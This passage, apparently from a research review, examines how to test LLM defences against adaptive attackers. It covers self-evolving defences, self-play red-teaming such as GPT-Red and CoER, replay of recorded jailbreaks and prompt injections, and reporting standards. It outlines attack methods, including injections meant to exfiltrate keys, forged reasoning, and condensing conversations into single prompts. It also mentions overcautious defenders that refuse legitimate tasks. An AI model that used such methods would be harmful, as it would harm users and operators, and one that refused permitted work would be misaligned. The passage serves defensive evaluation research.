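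The comparison included four defences that stay the same during the test. Llama Guard 3 is a classifier that screens inputs, SafeHarbor looks up stored safety rules, DRIFT isolates injected instructions, and GuardAgent uses a second model to check each action. They could look strong on a fixed test. With the model DeepSeek V4 Flash, for example, Llama Guard 3 cut the success rate of plain harmful requests from 25.9% to 2.8%.

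Le and colleagues then used two attacks that revise their prompts after reading the target's replies. One was X-Teaming. The other was AutoDAN-Turbo, which collects jailbreak strategies as it works. These are the success rates on HarmBench requests:

| Defence | DeepSeek V4 Flash: AutoDAN-Turbo | X-Teaming | GLM-5.2: AutoDAN-Turbo | X-Teaming | Kimi K3: AutoDAN-Turbo | X-Teaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
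| None | 98.0% | 50.0% | 30.3% | 15.6% | 19.4% | 28.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 97.9% | 39.9% | 29.3% | 14.9% | 16.6% | 15.6% |
| SafeHarbor | 93.4% | 35.2% | 23.1% | 10.1% | 12.2% | 13.9% |
| DRIFT | 79.7% | 50.7% | 27.8% | 13.1% | 19.1% | 20.8% |
| GuardAgent | 87.8% | 47.4% | 38.4% | 15.9% | 19.2% | 20.9% |
| Self-evolving | 17.8% | 7.8% | 7.1% | 8.5% | 10.4% | 10.5% |

On DeepSeek V4 Flash, the self-evolving defence let through less than a quarter as many attacks as the next-best defence. Its advantage on the other two models was often small. On GLM-5.2, for example, X-Teaming succeeded 8.5% of the time against the self-evolving defence and 10.1% of the time against SafeHarbor.

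A rate such as 7.8% is an average over a sequence of defences, because the agent's rules change between the first request and the last. In one series of 100 requests, AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded on 98 against the undefended agent and on 10 against the self-evolving one. Against the self-evolving agent, it succeeded on the earliest requests, while the memory was still empty, and on only a few scattered ones after that. The average therefore depends on how long the test runs. A defence that fails against the first eight attacks and then against one in fifty has a failure rate of about 10% over 100 attacks and 3% over 1,000.

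The order of the attacks can also change the result when the defence learns, even if the list of attacks is fixed. For example, the fiftieth attack may fail only because the third succeeded and the defence added a rule in response.

Le and colleagues tested how much continued learning mattered by stopping all of the defence's updates after the first 100 requests in one arm while X-Teaming continued. Over the whole series, X-Teaming succeeded on 23.4% of requests without a defence, 13.4% with the frozen rules and 9.4% when the defence kept learning. Most of the benefit thus came from rules the defence had written by the 100th request, which a fixed defence could also use.

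An average also weights every request equally, while an attacker may care about only one. Because this defence learns from successful attacks, an attacker can save a new method for the target that matters most. Le and colleagues acknowledge that the learned rules may not cover attacks very different from earlier failures. The defence also cannot learn from a successful attack that its judge misses, and in these tests the judge was the same model as the agent.

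Learning can also make an agent worse at legitimate work. On harmless tasks from the AgentHarm benchmark, the agent scored 66.9% without rules, 64.7% with rules frozen after the harmful tasks, and 63.1% when it kept learning during the harmless ones. Some legitimate tasks include steps that look harmful on their own, such as paying an investigator through a hidden website. The judge marked them as harmful, and the resulting rules blocked similar tasks. An attacker who understood this might trigger such rules on purpose to make the agent less useful.

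### Training both sides together

Developers can also let a defence learn before release, by training it against an attacker that is learning at the same time. This is *self-play*, a method better known from game-playing programs. Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-Red in repeated rounds, each with these steps:

1. The training program picks a task, such as a web search, and one of several defender models to carry it out.
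2. It picks a place where the attacker may write, such as one search result, and a goal, such as sending a secret key to an outside address.
3. The attacker tries drafts on the defender, sees what happens and submits one final attack.
4. The program discards the drafts, checks that the attack follows the rules and inserts it into the defender's task.
5. The attacker earns a reward if the attack reaches its goal. The defender earns one for resisting the attack and finishing its original task. The program then adjusts the weights of both models.

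As the defender improves, familiar attacks stop earning rewards, so the attacker has to look for others. In smaller experiments, Wallace and colleagues saw the attacker's success rate dip each time the defender learned to stop its current approach.

The reward for finishing the task is essential, because without it a defender could succeed by refusing everything. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) dealt with the same problem in chat in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*. A single model plays both attacker and defender. In half of the rounds, the attacker rewrites a harmless request to look dangerous, and it also wins if the defender refuses to answer.

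They prove a guarantee for an idealised version of this game. Each reply gets a score r, which is positive if the reply is good, negative if it is harmful and 0 if it is a plain refusal. The defender tries to raise r and the attacker tries to lower it. Suppose they reach an equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing its strategy alone, and let V be the average score there.

- The defender could switch to refusing everything, which would score 0. Since switching can't improve its result, V ≥ 0.
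- The attacker could switch to sending any single prompt a. Since this can't improve the attacker's result either, the score of the defender's reply to a is at least V.

At equilibrium, every prompt gets a reply with a score of 0 or more, including prompts the attacker never tried in training. But training may not reach an equilibrium, and a safe score means only that the scoring model classified the reply as safe. The actual training also used extra rewards that the proof leaves out.

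An attacker trained alone against an unchanging defender tends to become repetitive. Liu and colleagues found that such an attacker used a single tactic in 86% of its attacks, whereas no tactic exceeded 30% with self-play. In similar experiments by Wallace and colleagues, the attacker mainly improved against the defender it had trained on and did worse against others. This is a drawback when developers want varied attacks for training. It matters less in a test of one finished product, because one working method is enough to show a weakness.

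### Why training keeps earlier opponents

Two models that train only against each other's latest version can keep repeating the same strategies. Suppose an attacker can disguise its instructions as an invoice or a calendar entry, and a defender that learns to spot one disguise gradually forgets the other. The attacker uses invoices until the defender learns to block them, switches to calendar entries until the defender blocks those, and then goes back to invoices. The defender always beats the attacker it has just trained against, but it never becomes safe against both disguises. If training also includes old attackers, the defender has to block both at once.

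Keeping old defenders can help the attacker in a similar way, by forcing it to find out what kind of opponent it faces. When Wallace and colleagues used only one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. They then trained an attacker against nine frozen models. The attacks it found for one model often failed on the others, which suggests it had learned to look for each model's particular weaknesses.

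In *CoER*, Zhang and colleagues kept up to four earlier versions of each side. Of the training episodes that included an attack, 40% paired the latest attacker with the latest defender, 50% paired one of them with an earlier opponent, and the rest used fixed templates. Training with earlier opponents produced a clearly stronger attacker, which succeeded against the untrained model 65.7% of the time, compared with 57.4% without them. The defender benefited much less. Adaptive attacks against it succeeded 26.4% of the time, compared with 28.5% without earlier opponents, a difference that could easily be noise with 1,187 cases and one training run for each arrangement.

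### What made the difference in *CoER*

Zhang and colleagues used the model Qwen3.5-9B as an agent for tasks such as banking, travel and email. They tested each version of the agent against fixed templates and against an adaptive attacker that had frozen weights but could react to the agent during a task. The final column below gives the share of tasks that the agent completed under adaptive attack without the attack succeeding.

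| Defender's training | ASR, fixed templates | ASR, adaptive attacker | Tasks completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.1% | 41.3% | 39.6% |
| Fixed templates, with GRPO | 6.2% | 39.8% | 36.9% |
| Fixed templates, with PPO | 5.0% | 31.0% | 46.7% |
| Latest attacker only | 4.6% | 28.1% | 52.9% |
| Latest and earlier attackers | 4.4% | 25.8% | 54.8% |
| Full method | 0.4% | 0.2% | 76.2% |

GRPO and PPO are reinforcement learning methods. GRPO compares each result with others from the same group, while PPO uses a second network to predict how well a run will go. Training the defence with GRPO more than halved the success of the fixed templates but barely affected the adaptive attacker. A developer who tested only with templates would have seen a large improvement and missed how little it helped against the adaptive attacker. They would also have found GRPO and PPO nearly equal, although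 the adaptive attacker's success rate was about nine percentage points lower after PPO than after GRPO.

Training against a learning attacker did better than training on templates, but attacks still succeeded about 26% of the time. The last stage brought that rate down to 0.2%. In that stage, two stronger models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, carried out training tasks while the attackers from the earlier stage tried to hijack them. Zhang and colleagues kept runs in which the task succeeded and the attack failed, and trained the defender to copy what the stronger models had done.

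They also varied the demonstrations and the defender's earlier training in this last stage. When a model with no earlier safety training was given demonstrations of the stronger models facing fixed attacks, the adaptive attacker's success rate fell to 15.0%, compared with 25.8% after joint training without demonstrations. Demonstrations recorded against the trained attackers instead lowered the rate to 6.0%, or to about 0.2% when the defender had also gone through joint training. So the learning attacker contributed, but much of the improvement came from copying models that were already hard to hijack.

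The 0.2% was also measured against an attacker from the same training process, and some of the demonstrations showed how to resist related attackers. The figure doesn't measure how the defender would fare against someone who starts work after the defender is finished.

### Go programs that lost again after each fix

KataGo is a Go program that plays far better than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a second program trained only to beat KataGo, which stayed frozen during the training. This adversary exploits KataGo's poor judgement of groups of stones that form a closed loop. Longer thinking did not remove the weakness, and the adversary could win even when KataGo searched up to ten million positions per move. One of the paper's authors learned the trick and used it, without a computer's help, to beat several superhuman programs.

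KataGo's developers then added such positions to its training, and later added more variants that online players had found. A few tenths of a percent of its practice games started from these positions. The new versions defended well against the original adversary, so testing with that adversary would have made the problem look solved.

A year of training the Go program KataGo against a known weakness, its handling of loops of stones, did not remove that weakness. An existing adversary, trained further against the improved KataGo of May 2023, won 47% of games. The versions from December 2023 and May 2024 had gone through more than twice as much of this defensive training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports a new adversary that won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version, again by attacking loops. A human expert could also reproduce these attacks. The two percentages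 don't show that KataGo was getting worse, because the adversaries differed and the later KataGo searched more positions per move.

Go is in some ways an easy case for the defender. The rules never change, nobody disputes who won, and the developers knew exactly what kind of position to fix. But the adversaries could practise against a frozen copy for as long as their makers could pay for it, and an attacker on a commercial chatbot may get far fewer tries.

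When developers train a defence against a particular attacker, a low success rate for that attacker mainly confirms that the training worked. Users need to know how high the success rate can rise when the defence stays fixed and the attacker keeps improving. To find out, testers must wait until the defence is finished, train an attacker against it, and then measure the success rate. If the developers fix what this attacker finds, they have a new defence, and testers must train a new attacker against it.

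### Attackers that come after the defence

Zhang and colleagues froze their finished defender and then continued to train one of their attackers against it. The attacker's success rate started at 0.36%, peaked at 0.59% and then fell below where it had started. This is better evidence than the 0.2% figure, because the defence could no longer respond.

*CoER* still tests only one attacker, which had few successes to learn from because only about one run in 280 (0.36%) succeeds. Yin and colleagues got around this problem by training on weaker targets first. The attacker in *CoER* had also trained against weaker defenders earlier, which should have helped, but it was built on the same base model as the defender and came out of the same process.

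Other attackers did better. Four attackers left out of the joint training, with two attempts each, together broke 59 of the 1,187 cases (5.0%). On a separate benchmark, an attacker based on GPT-5.4 succeeded in 134 of 949 cases (14.1%), even though it had no training for the task and could rewrite each attack only once.

The attacker from *CoER* and GPT-5.4 were about equally successful against the untrained model, at 41.3% and 37.4%. Before the imitation stage, their success rates had fallen to 25.8% and 15.8%. That stage cut the *CoER* attacker's rate to 0.2%, but GPT-5.4's only to 14.1%. Some of this contrast may come from the benchmarks' different attack goals. Still, the imitation stage seems to have taught the defender a great deal about its own training partners and much less about other attackers.

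Liu and colleagues also tried outside attacks on the models they had trained by self-play. PAIR, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites one prompt, lost between 39% and 51% of its success. X-Teaming, which can use a whole conversation, held up much better:

| Model | X-Teaming before self-play | X-Teaming after self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 88% | 62% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88% | 80% |
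| Qwen2.5-14B | 76% | 66% |

During self-play the attacker wrote only one prompt per round, so the defender had no practice with long conversations. PAIR and X-Teaming only reacted to the finished models, without training against them. X-Teaming still succeeded most of the time, while PAIR succeeded in 11% to 19% of cases.

GPT-Red is the largest published effort of this kind. OpenAI used about as much computing power on it as on the reinforcement learning stage of its recent production models. GPT-Red attacked GPT-5.1 in scenarios from a public contest and succeeded in 84% of them, compared with 13% for human testers, according to OpenAI's announcement of GPT-Red (July 2026). It had trained against models up to GPT-5.5 and could break nearly all of them. OpenAI then used it to write prompt injections for training the next model, GPT-5.6.

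The new model resisted most of GPT-Red's attacks. In a repeat of the contest scenarios, where the attacker could test drafts on the model, fewer than 4% of attacks succeeded. Only 0.05% succeeded when GPT-Red used direct injections, in which the attacker writes to the model as a user. Another Attack imitates the model's private reasoning so that the model treats the attacker's instructions as its own. This worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6. OpenAI also reports that the model's general abilities did not suffer.

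But GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks, while GPT-Red's weights were set before GPT-5.6 existed, so GPT-Red could adapt to it only during the test. Wallace and colleagues reduced this problem by holding some material out of training, including the most successful half of one set of attacks and every task in which an agent writes code. On these harder tests, between 11% and just under half of the attacks succeeded. Some of these successes may be scoring errors, but the rates are far above the 0.05%.

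OpenAI plans to train stronger attackers as its models improve, and one trained against the finished GPT-5.6 would provide the missing test. Until then, the attacker that Yin and colleagues built provides some outside evidence. Given ten tries, it beat a model of the same generation as GPT-5.6 in more than a sixth of cases.

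## Can recorded attacks stand in for a live adversary?

A live adversary costs money to run and may attack differently each time. A tester can instead record the attacks from one test and send them to every later system. Replay is cheap, anyone with the file can repeat it, and every system faces the same messages. But the adversary chose those messages in response to the original target. A new target would have answered differently, and the adversary would have changed its next move.

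Suppose a tester takes the eight emails that found the gap at 700 in the guessing game and replays them against a filter with its gap at 300. The first email, version 512, fails as before, but the hint is now "lower" instead of "higher". The replay still sends 768 next, and all eight emails fail. A live attacker would have tried 256 next and reached 300 on the eighth try. The recording can beat only 8 of the 1,023 possible filters, while a live attacker can beat any of them within ten tries. Like ordinary regret, replay leaves out how the adversary would have responded.

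A successful replay still proves something, because the new target really did what the attacker wanted. A failed replay is much weaker evidence.

### Replaying 62 successful attacks

Jain and colleagues tested replay with 62 successful attack runs from their 21-scenario benchmark. From each run, they took all the attacker's messages up to the success and sent them in order, three times to each of three models. Every message went to a fresh session, and a trial ended at the first success.

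| Model the attacks had beaten | Replayed on Opus 4.6 | Replayed on GPT-5.4 | Replayed on Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 (12 sequences) | 16/36 (44%) | 5/36 (14%) | 3/36 (8%) |
| GPT-5.4 (12 sequences) | 1/36 (3%) | 25/36 (69%) | 26/36 (72%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (38 sequences) | 3/114 (3%) | 6/114 (5%) | 84/114 (74%) |

The attacks worked again in 125 of 186 trials (67%) on the model they had originally succeeded against, but worked in 44 of 372 trials (12%) on a different model.

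Even when identical messages were replayed against the same model, a third of the trials failed. Models sample their replies at random, so some of the original successes were partly luck. The 67% success rate is also for whole sequences, including earlier messages that had failed the first time. Those messages could succeed on replay, so the rate for the message that originally succeeded could be lower.

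Transfer between models was very uneven. Attacks that had beaten GPT-5.4 worked on Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, about as often as on GPT-5.4 itself. Attacks that had beaten Gemini worked on GPT-5.4 in only 6 of 114.

One possible explanation is that an attack good enough to beat a resistant model will also beat weaker ones. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) reports a similar pattern for prompt injections. On average, 82.5% of the tasks hijacked on GPT-5 were also hijacked on other models, compared with 39.1% of those hijacked on DeepSeek-R1, a less robust model. The paper concludes that attackers can develop attacks against the most robust agent and expect them to work on weaker ones.

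The attacks on Opus don't fit this explanation. Opus was the hardest of the three models to beat in the live benchmark, yet attacks that beat it seldom worked on the other two. The models seem to have different weaknesses. Of the 25 live successes against Opus, nine came from the scenario with a previous user's password, in which the other two models each failed only once. Of the 53 live successes against Gemini, 19 came from four scenarios in which no attacker beat either of the other models. Replaying such attacks on another model mostly shows that it doesn't share the weakness.

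The sample contains only attacks that had succeeded, so neither percentage describes recorded attacks in general. Attacks that failed on Gemini might have worked on GPT-5.4, but the experiment excluded them.

Replay can also distort comparisons between models. When each model faces only the attacks recorded against the other two, the success rate is 40% on Gemini, 7% on GPT-5.4 and 3% on Opus, compared with 17%, 10% and 8% in the live test. The order is the same, but Gemini looks 15 times as vulnerable as Opus in the replay and only about twice as vulnerable in the live test. The two sets of rates aren't strictly comparable, because the replay covers only scenarios where some attack had worked. Including the attacks recorded against each model itself raises Gemini's rate to 61%, partly because 38 of the 62 sequences were recorded against Gemini. Recorded attacks are likely to succeed most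 often against the model that most of them were recorded against.

### Old emails, new models

Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed recorded attack emails against models from outside their contest. The emails succeeded 58% of the time on GPT-4o, 47% on GPT-5 mini and 22.8% on GPT-5 with high reasoning effort. They also succeeded 32% of the time on MetaSecAlign, a model with extra training against injections, although attacks from existing benchmarks had worked on it less than 5% of the time. Attacks in other agent benchmarks had succeeded against GPT-5 at most 0.2% of the time. Recorded human attacks can therefore expose weaknesses that a small set of templates misses. Someone attacking GPT-5 live could start with the same emails and then improve them.

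A low success rate in replay is harder to interpret. *CounterSteer* (2026) tests a defence against prompt injection by replaying emails from the same contest against the model gpt-oss-20b. With the defence, none of the attacks succeeded in 2,052 trials. Without it, only about 7% did, so the model already resisted most of the recorded attacks. Of the attacks that worked without the defence, 90% to 97% used forged conversation turns or tool calls, which the defence was built to stop. The result is therefore good evidence that the defence stops attacks of that type, but only weak evidence that it stops others. The paper labels the experiment a replay of human attacks rather than a test of live adaptation.

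Fixed tests also become less useful as models improve. *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2025) reports that newer models quickly learn to handle static test cases, and that methods that interact with the target model find failures with fewer queries.

### Fitting a conversation into one prompt

An attack that someone developed by reacting to a model's replies can sometimes work without that exchange. In *One-Shot is Enough*, Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025) started from 537 successful jailbreak conversations that Li and colleagues had collected from human testers. They used a program with fixed rules to combine the tester's messages from each conversation into a single prompt, leaving out the model's replies. The program used three layouts: a bulleted list, a numbered list and something resembling computer code.

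They compared these prompts with the original conversations on four models. A judge model scored each final reply from 0 to 1, and a score of at least 0.25 counted as a success.

| Model | Original conversation | Bulleted | Numbered | Code-like | Best of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.5% | 81.4% | 68.2% | 85.8% | 89.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 67.0% | 63.1% | 62.6% | 59.2% | 70.6% |
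| Mistral 7B | 80.1% | 88.8% | 87.5% | 86.8% | 95.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 88.5% | 83.2% | 87.3% | 88.6% | 95.5% |

The paper's headline gain of up to 17.5 percentage points comes from the last column, where the attacker gets three tries and the original conversation gets only one. With a single layout, the change ranges from a loss of 7.8 points to a gain of 14.3. Six of the twelve single-layout results are higher than the original and six are lower, so condensing the conversation did little to weaken the attack on average.

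The replies did tend to become less harmful. The share with the maximum score of 1 fell in ten of the twelve comparisons. On GPT-4o mini, for example, it fell from 31.7% to between 15.6% and 22.9%, depending on the layout. Llama Guard 3, a separate safety filter, missed 66.1% of the original conversations but only 57% to 59% of the condensed prompts, depending on the layout.

For most of these attacks, the testers needed the model's replies to find the attack but not to deliver it. There were exceptions. For instance, telling the model to continue from its own refusal worked less well in a single prompt, because the prompt contained no refusal to continue from.

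The original conversations are also replays, because the testers wrote them while talking to other models. The first column therefore doesn't show what a person could achieve by reacting to GPT-4o. The experiment compares two ways of delivering a recorded attack, and a live attacker might do better than either.

### Traffic that ignores the car

Researchers who test self-driving cars face the same problem with recorded traffic. *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) describes nuPlan, a benchmark built from 1,282 hours of human driving in four cities. It tests planners, the programs that choose a car's path, in three ways.

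- In an **open-loop** test, the car follows the human driver's recorded path, whatever the planner proposes. The score depends on how close the planner's proposals are to what the human did.
- In a **closed-loop test with replayed traffic**, the planner controls the car, but everyone else on the road repeats their recorded movements.
- In a **closed-loop test with reactive traffic**, other vehicles can also respond to the car, for example by braking. Pedestrians and cyclists still follow the recording.

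Karnchanachari and colleagues ran four planners through all three tests, with scores from 0 to 1.

| Planner | Open-loop | Closed-loop, replayed traffic | Closed-loop, reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple (straight line at constant speed) | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.37 |
| IDM (a rule for following the car ahead) | 0.30 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Raster (learned) | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| UrbanDriver (learned) | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.67 |

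UrbanDriver, which imitates human drivers, did much better than IDM in the open-loop test but worse when the planners controlled the car. A planner's small errors can lead it into situations that never appeared in its training data. This doesn't happen in an open-loop test because the car stays on the human's path.

Letting the traffic react made little difference here and didn't change the order of the planners. But replayed traffic can distort results in other ways, since a replayed car may drive into the tested car if the tested car brakes earlier than the human driver did. *AETHER* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that tests with replayed traffic inflated collision rates but undercounted the collisions that the tested car caused.

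Tests with reactive traffic are only as reliable as their model of how other drivers react. In nuPlan, the other vehicles follow a rule similar to the IDM planner's, and Karnchanachari and colleagues warn that this may give that planner an unfair advantage. *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) replaced the rule with a learned model of human traffic for the vehicles most likely to interact with the tested car. The ranking of the leading planners changed on a set of hard scenarios, as these scores out of 100 show.

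| Planner | Rule-based traffic | Learned traffic |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Hybrid (mostly rules) | 76.1 | 67.4 |
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 75.2 | 67.3 |
| Diffusion-Planner (learned) | 68.8 | 75.7 |
| PlanTF (learned) | 60.3 | 73.4 |

On randomly selected scenarios, all eight planners ranked in the same order with either kind of traffic. Peng and colleagues consider the learned traffic fairer because it behaves more like human drivers. It could also favour learned planners, just as the old rule may have favoured IDM. Diffusion-Planner, for example, uses the same kind of generative model as the learned traffic.

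A recording can also fail when it controls the tested car. *CaRL* (2025) includes a nuPlan test in which the car follows the human driver's recorded path. The car scored 93.5 out of 100 with replayed traffic but 80.3 with rule-based reactive traffic. The recorded path suited the original traffic and couldn't adjust when the other cars moved differently.

Recorded driving can still be informative if researchers choose the right measure. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) found no correlation between distance from the human's path and closed-loop results across seven driving methods. An open-loop score that accounts for safety correlated strongly with closed-loop results across eight methods, although some methods ranked differently on the two. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) therefore recommends using at least one test based on real recordings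 and one in which the traffic reacts.

### Similar averages, different verdicts

Language model tests can use the same three designs. *TurnFlow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether assistants keep track of a user's changing requirements over a conversation. A program played the user and wrote each message in response to the assistant's last reply. This user wasn't trying to cause harm, but the problem with replay is the same.

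Judging by average pass rates, replay looks like a good substitute for a live user. In 200 matched cases, the assistants passed 36.5% of the time with the live user, 35.0% with recorded user messages, and 32.5% when they received a complete recorded conversation and had to write only the last reply.

Individual results, however, depended heavily on which assistant had taken part in the recorded conversation. Chen and colleagues looked at scenarios that one assistant had passed live and another had failed. When each assistant received the user messages recorded with the other, the one that had failed now passed in 45.8% of cases, and the one that had passed now failed in 54.2%. Replaying an assistant's own recording changed the verdict only 3.6% of the time. A new live conversation might have changed more verdicts than that, so some of the effect of swapping recordings could be ordinary variation.

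The effect was larger still when the recording included the other assistant's replies, with 62.5% and 60.4% of verdicts changing. This matters when a jailbreak conversation is replayed with the old model's cooperative replies left in, because the new model then starts from a conversation in which it seems to have agreed already. The result reflects the old model's behaviour as well as the new one's.

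### When replay is the right test

Replay works well for checking whether a patch stops a known attack, but one failed attempt isn't enough, because an attack that still works can fail by chance. At the average same-model success rate of 67% in the experiment by Jain and colleagues, three independent replays would all fail about 4% of the time even if the patch did nothing. At the 44% rate for Opus, it would take six replays to bring that chance below 4%. The tester should first replay the attack several times on the unpatched system to estimate how often it works.

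The email contest shows how much such a check can miss. Abdelnabi and colleagues ran two versions of a text classifier on the same 25,323 attacks from the first phase. The older version caught 60.4% and the newer one 67.8%, so the update improved detection of known attacks. In the second phase, participants faced an updated classifier and several other new defences. The newer version caught only 48.7% of the 3,688 attacks recorded in that phase. The organisers had changed many things at once, so the classifier update may not be why participants wrote attacks that were harder to catch. Still, the classifier's score on old attacks was a poor guide to its score on new ones.

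Replay can also confirm a reported failure. One successful replay shows that the failure can happen again, but a few unsuccessful ones don't show that the report was wrong. The tester needs the exact messages, the model version and settings, and any earlier conversation that the target could see. Saving the new replies matters too. Jain and colleagues didn't save them in their replay experiment, so nobody can rescore those trials with a different definition of success.

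Finally, replay is the natural way to measure transfer, because it tests whether the same attack works elsewhere. Researchers should report results for each pair of source and target, since an average can hide large differences. In the experiment by Jain and colleagues, the overall transfer rate was 12%, but individual rates ranged from 3% to 72%.

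## How should an adaptive test be run and counted?

The success rate of an adaptive attack depends on the rules of the test as well as on the target. Testers therefore need to set the rules before the first attempt, publish them with the result, and calculate the success rate in a way that fits them.

### The reporting list

| Choice | What to report |
|---|---|
| Knowledge | What the adversary knew about the target and its defences, and which systems it practised on |
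| Feedback | What came back after each attempt, such as a bare failure, the full reply, a score or the agent's actions |
| Memory | What the adversary kept from earlier attempts and runs, and what the target kept |
| Budget | Attempts per run, runs per task, queries used in preparation, computation, and working time for people |
| Stopping rule | What ended a run, what ended the whole test, and when the tester chose these rules |
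| Judge | Who or what decided success, by which criterion, with what error rate, and whether the adversary saw the verdicts |

For the email assistant, the entry might read as follows. The attacker is a language model that has read a description of the mail filter but has never practised on it. After each email, it learns whether the message passed the filter and what the assistant replied. The attacker keeps all its earlier emails and their results, while the assistant starts afresh with each email. Each run ends at the first success or after 15 attempts, and the test ends after 300 runs. A program counts a success only if the assistant sends the specified text to the specified address.

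Small differences in what an attacker knows can change a test's result. *False Floors* (Bhatti and Vaddina, 2026) studied attackers that could only choose among six ready-made injection templates. With a standard template, five models flagged the injection in 6.2% of cases on average. An attacker that had to pick one template for all five models did no better, at 6.3%. An attacker that knew which model it faced cut the rate to 2.3%.

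Developers often leave out even basic counts. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, reviewed nine public safety documents on frontier models and found only one result with exact counts of both harmful outcomes and trials.

### What matters most for each kind of adversary

For a fixed list, readers need to know where the attacks came from, which target they were developed against, whether the defence's developers trained on them, and how many times the tester sent each one.

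For a reactive adversary, feedback, memory and budget matter most.

A learning adversary's result depends on its training, so testers should report which targets it trained on, how many times they repeated the training, and when they stopped. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained an attacker three times against a defender that was also learning, and measured how much its attacks on the same request differed. In two of the three runs, this variety first rose to 1.41 and 1.66 times its starting level. By the end, it had fallen to between 0.61 and 0.63 times that level in all three. A tester who stopped after two updates could have reported that variety increased. When testing a finished defence, testers should make sure the attacker's last round of training comes after the defence's.

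Testers who use human attackers should report the participants' experience, pay and time limits, and whether they could choose their tasks. People learn from one task to the next. If everyone attacks the undefended system first, the defended one will face more practised attackers, so testers should assign the order at random. They should also report the number of participants alongside the number of submissions, because thousands of messages from one person show only what that person could do.

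### Comparison arms

To find out what caused a success rate, testers can repeat the test with one thing changed.

| Comparison arm | What the gap from the full attack shows |
|---|---|
| The same attacker without any history | The combined value of the target's replies and of not repeating itself |
| The same attacker, seeing its own earlier attempts but no results | The value of feedback from the target |
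| The same attacker, given the history of another task | The value of accurate feedback, as opposed to having any history at all |
| A good fixed list with the same number of attempts | Whether the full attack does better than good preparation |
| The full attack on an undefended target | How much protection the defence gives |
| The full attack again, with new random draws | How much results vary by chance |
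| The full attack on a target known to be vulnerable | Whether the attack works at all |

The history control by Jain and colleagues used the no-history arm, and *CoER* used the history of another task.

The fixed attack that takes the least effort is to send the plain request repeatedly. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) sent 160 requests from an earlier jailbreak study to Llama 2 7B, 50 times each, with the model's randomness set high. At least one reply counted as a success for 83% of the requests. The best of the 17 jailbreak methods in the earlier study reached 88% with about 50 tries, and most of the others stayed below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so these figures are only roughly comparable. Many of the requests were also barely harmful, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. Even so, a new jailbreak that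 gets 50 tries should have to beat 50 tries of the plain request.

*PISmith* (2026) describes an attacker trained by reinforcement learning to write prompt injections. It reports one-try success rates for fixed and search-based attacks, but both one-try and ten-try rates for trained attackers, so a reader could easily compare rates based on different numbers of tries. Only the one-try rates are comparable, and they still leave out any queries an attacker made while preparing.

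The vulnerable target in the last row is a *positive control*. An attack that fails against every system, or succeeds against every system, is of little use for telling safe systems from unsafe ones. Kaur illustrates this with invented rates. Suppose an attack beats 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed run then divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. If the attack instead beats 85% of acceptable models, one failed run divides those odds by only 1.5.

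Repeating the same attack shows how much of a difference between results is noise. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested whether seven safeguards failed on the same harmful requests. They first ran one attack several times on a model with no safeguards and compared which requests succeeded. The correlation between two runs was only 0.62, where 1 would mean identical results. A correlation of about 0.6 between two safeguards could therefore be noise rather than a sign that they fail on partly different requests. None of the 21 pairs of safeguards had a correlation clearly different from that of the repeated runs.

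### What does the number estimate?

Two success rates are comparable only if they estimate the same thing. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a study that reported 89% for one jailbreak method and 31% for another. The first method produced 392 replies per request and a scoring model picked the most promising one, while the second method got a single reply. A request with a 1% chance of success per try will succeed at least once in 392 tries 98% of the time, so the two figures don't show which method is better.

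Even a single experiment can produce very different success rates, depending on whether runs or attempts are counted. In the main benchmark of Jain and colleagues, attackers succeeded in 108 of 945 runs, or 11.4%. Those runs contained 13,189 attempts, so the success rate per attempt was 0.8%.

Sometimes a report gives the rate of harm per prompt when readers need the rate per reply. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports four harmful cases among 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five replies to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, but the card doesn't include the number of harmful replies, so readers can't calculate how often a user would receive one.

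With layered defences, Alotaibi and Ahmed separate three questions that are easy to confuse:

- If an attacker designs a new prompt for each safeguard, can it get the same harmful requests past all of them?
- If two safeguards receive the same prompt, do they fail together?
- If an attacker targets the complete system, how often does it succeed?

An answer to one question doesn't settle the others. A prompt designed to get past one filter may trigger another, so an attacker could beat each safeguard separately and still fail against the two together. Users need the answer to the third question, which requires attacking the whole system. Estimates built from the safeguards' separate results were too optimistic here. For example, they predicted that the system would refuse 60% of harmless requests, but it refused 83%.

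The results also depended on the choice of attack, not only on the strength of the safeguard. One guard model, which classifies prompts and replies, let through only 3% of the requests under a genetic search, which combines and mutates prompts. It let through 19% under a second attack, in which a language model rewrote its own prompts, although this attack had only a thirtieth of the budget.

### Counting runs instead of attempts

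In an adaptive run, each attempt builds on earlier ones, and all of them share the same task, attacker and target. An expert who sends a hundred probes, choosing each in light of the last, has therefore run one trial, as Kaur points out. A second trial means starting over with a different person or new random draws, and carrying nothing over from the first.

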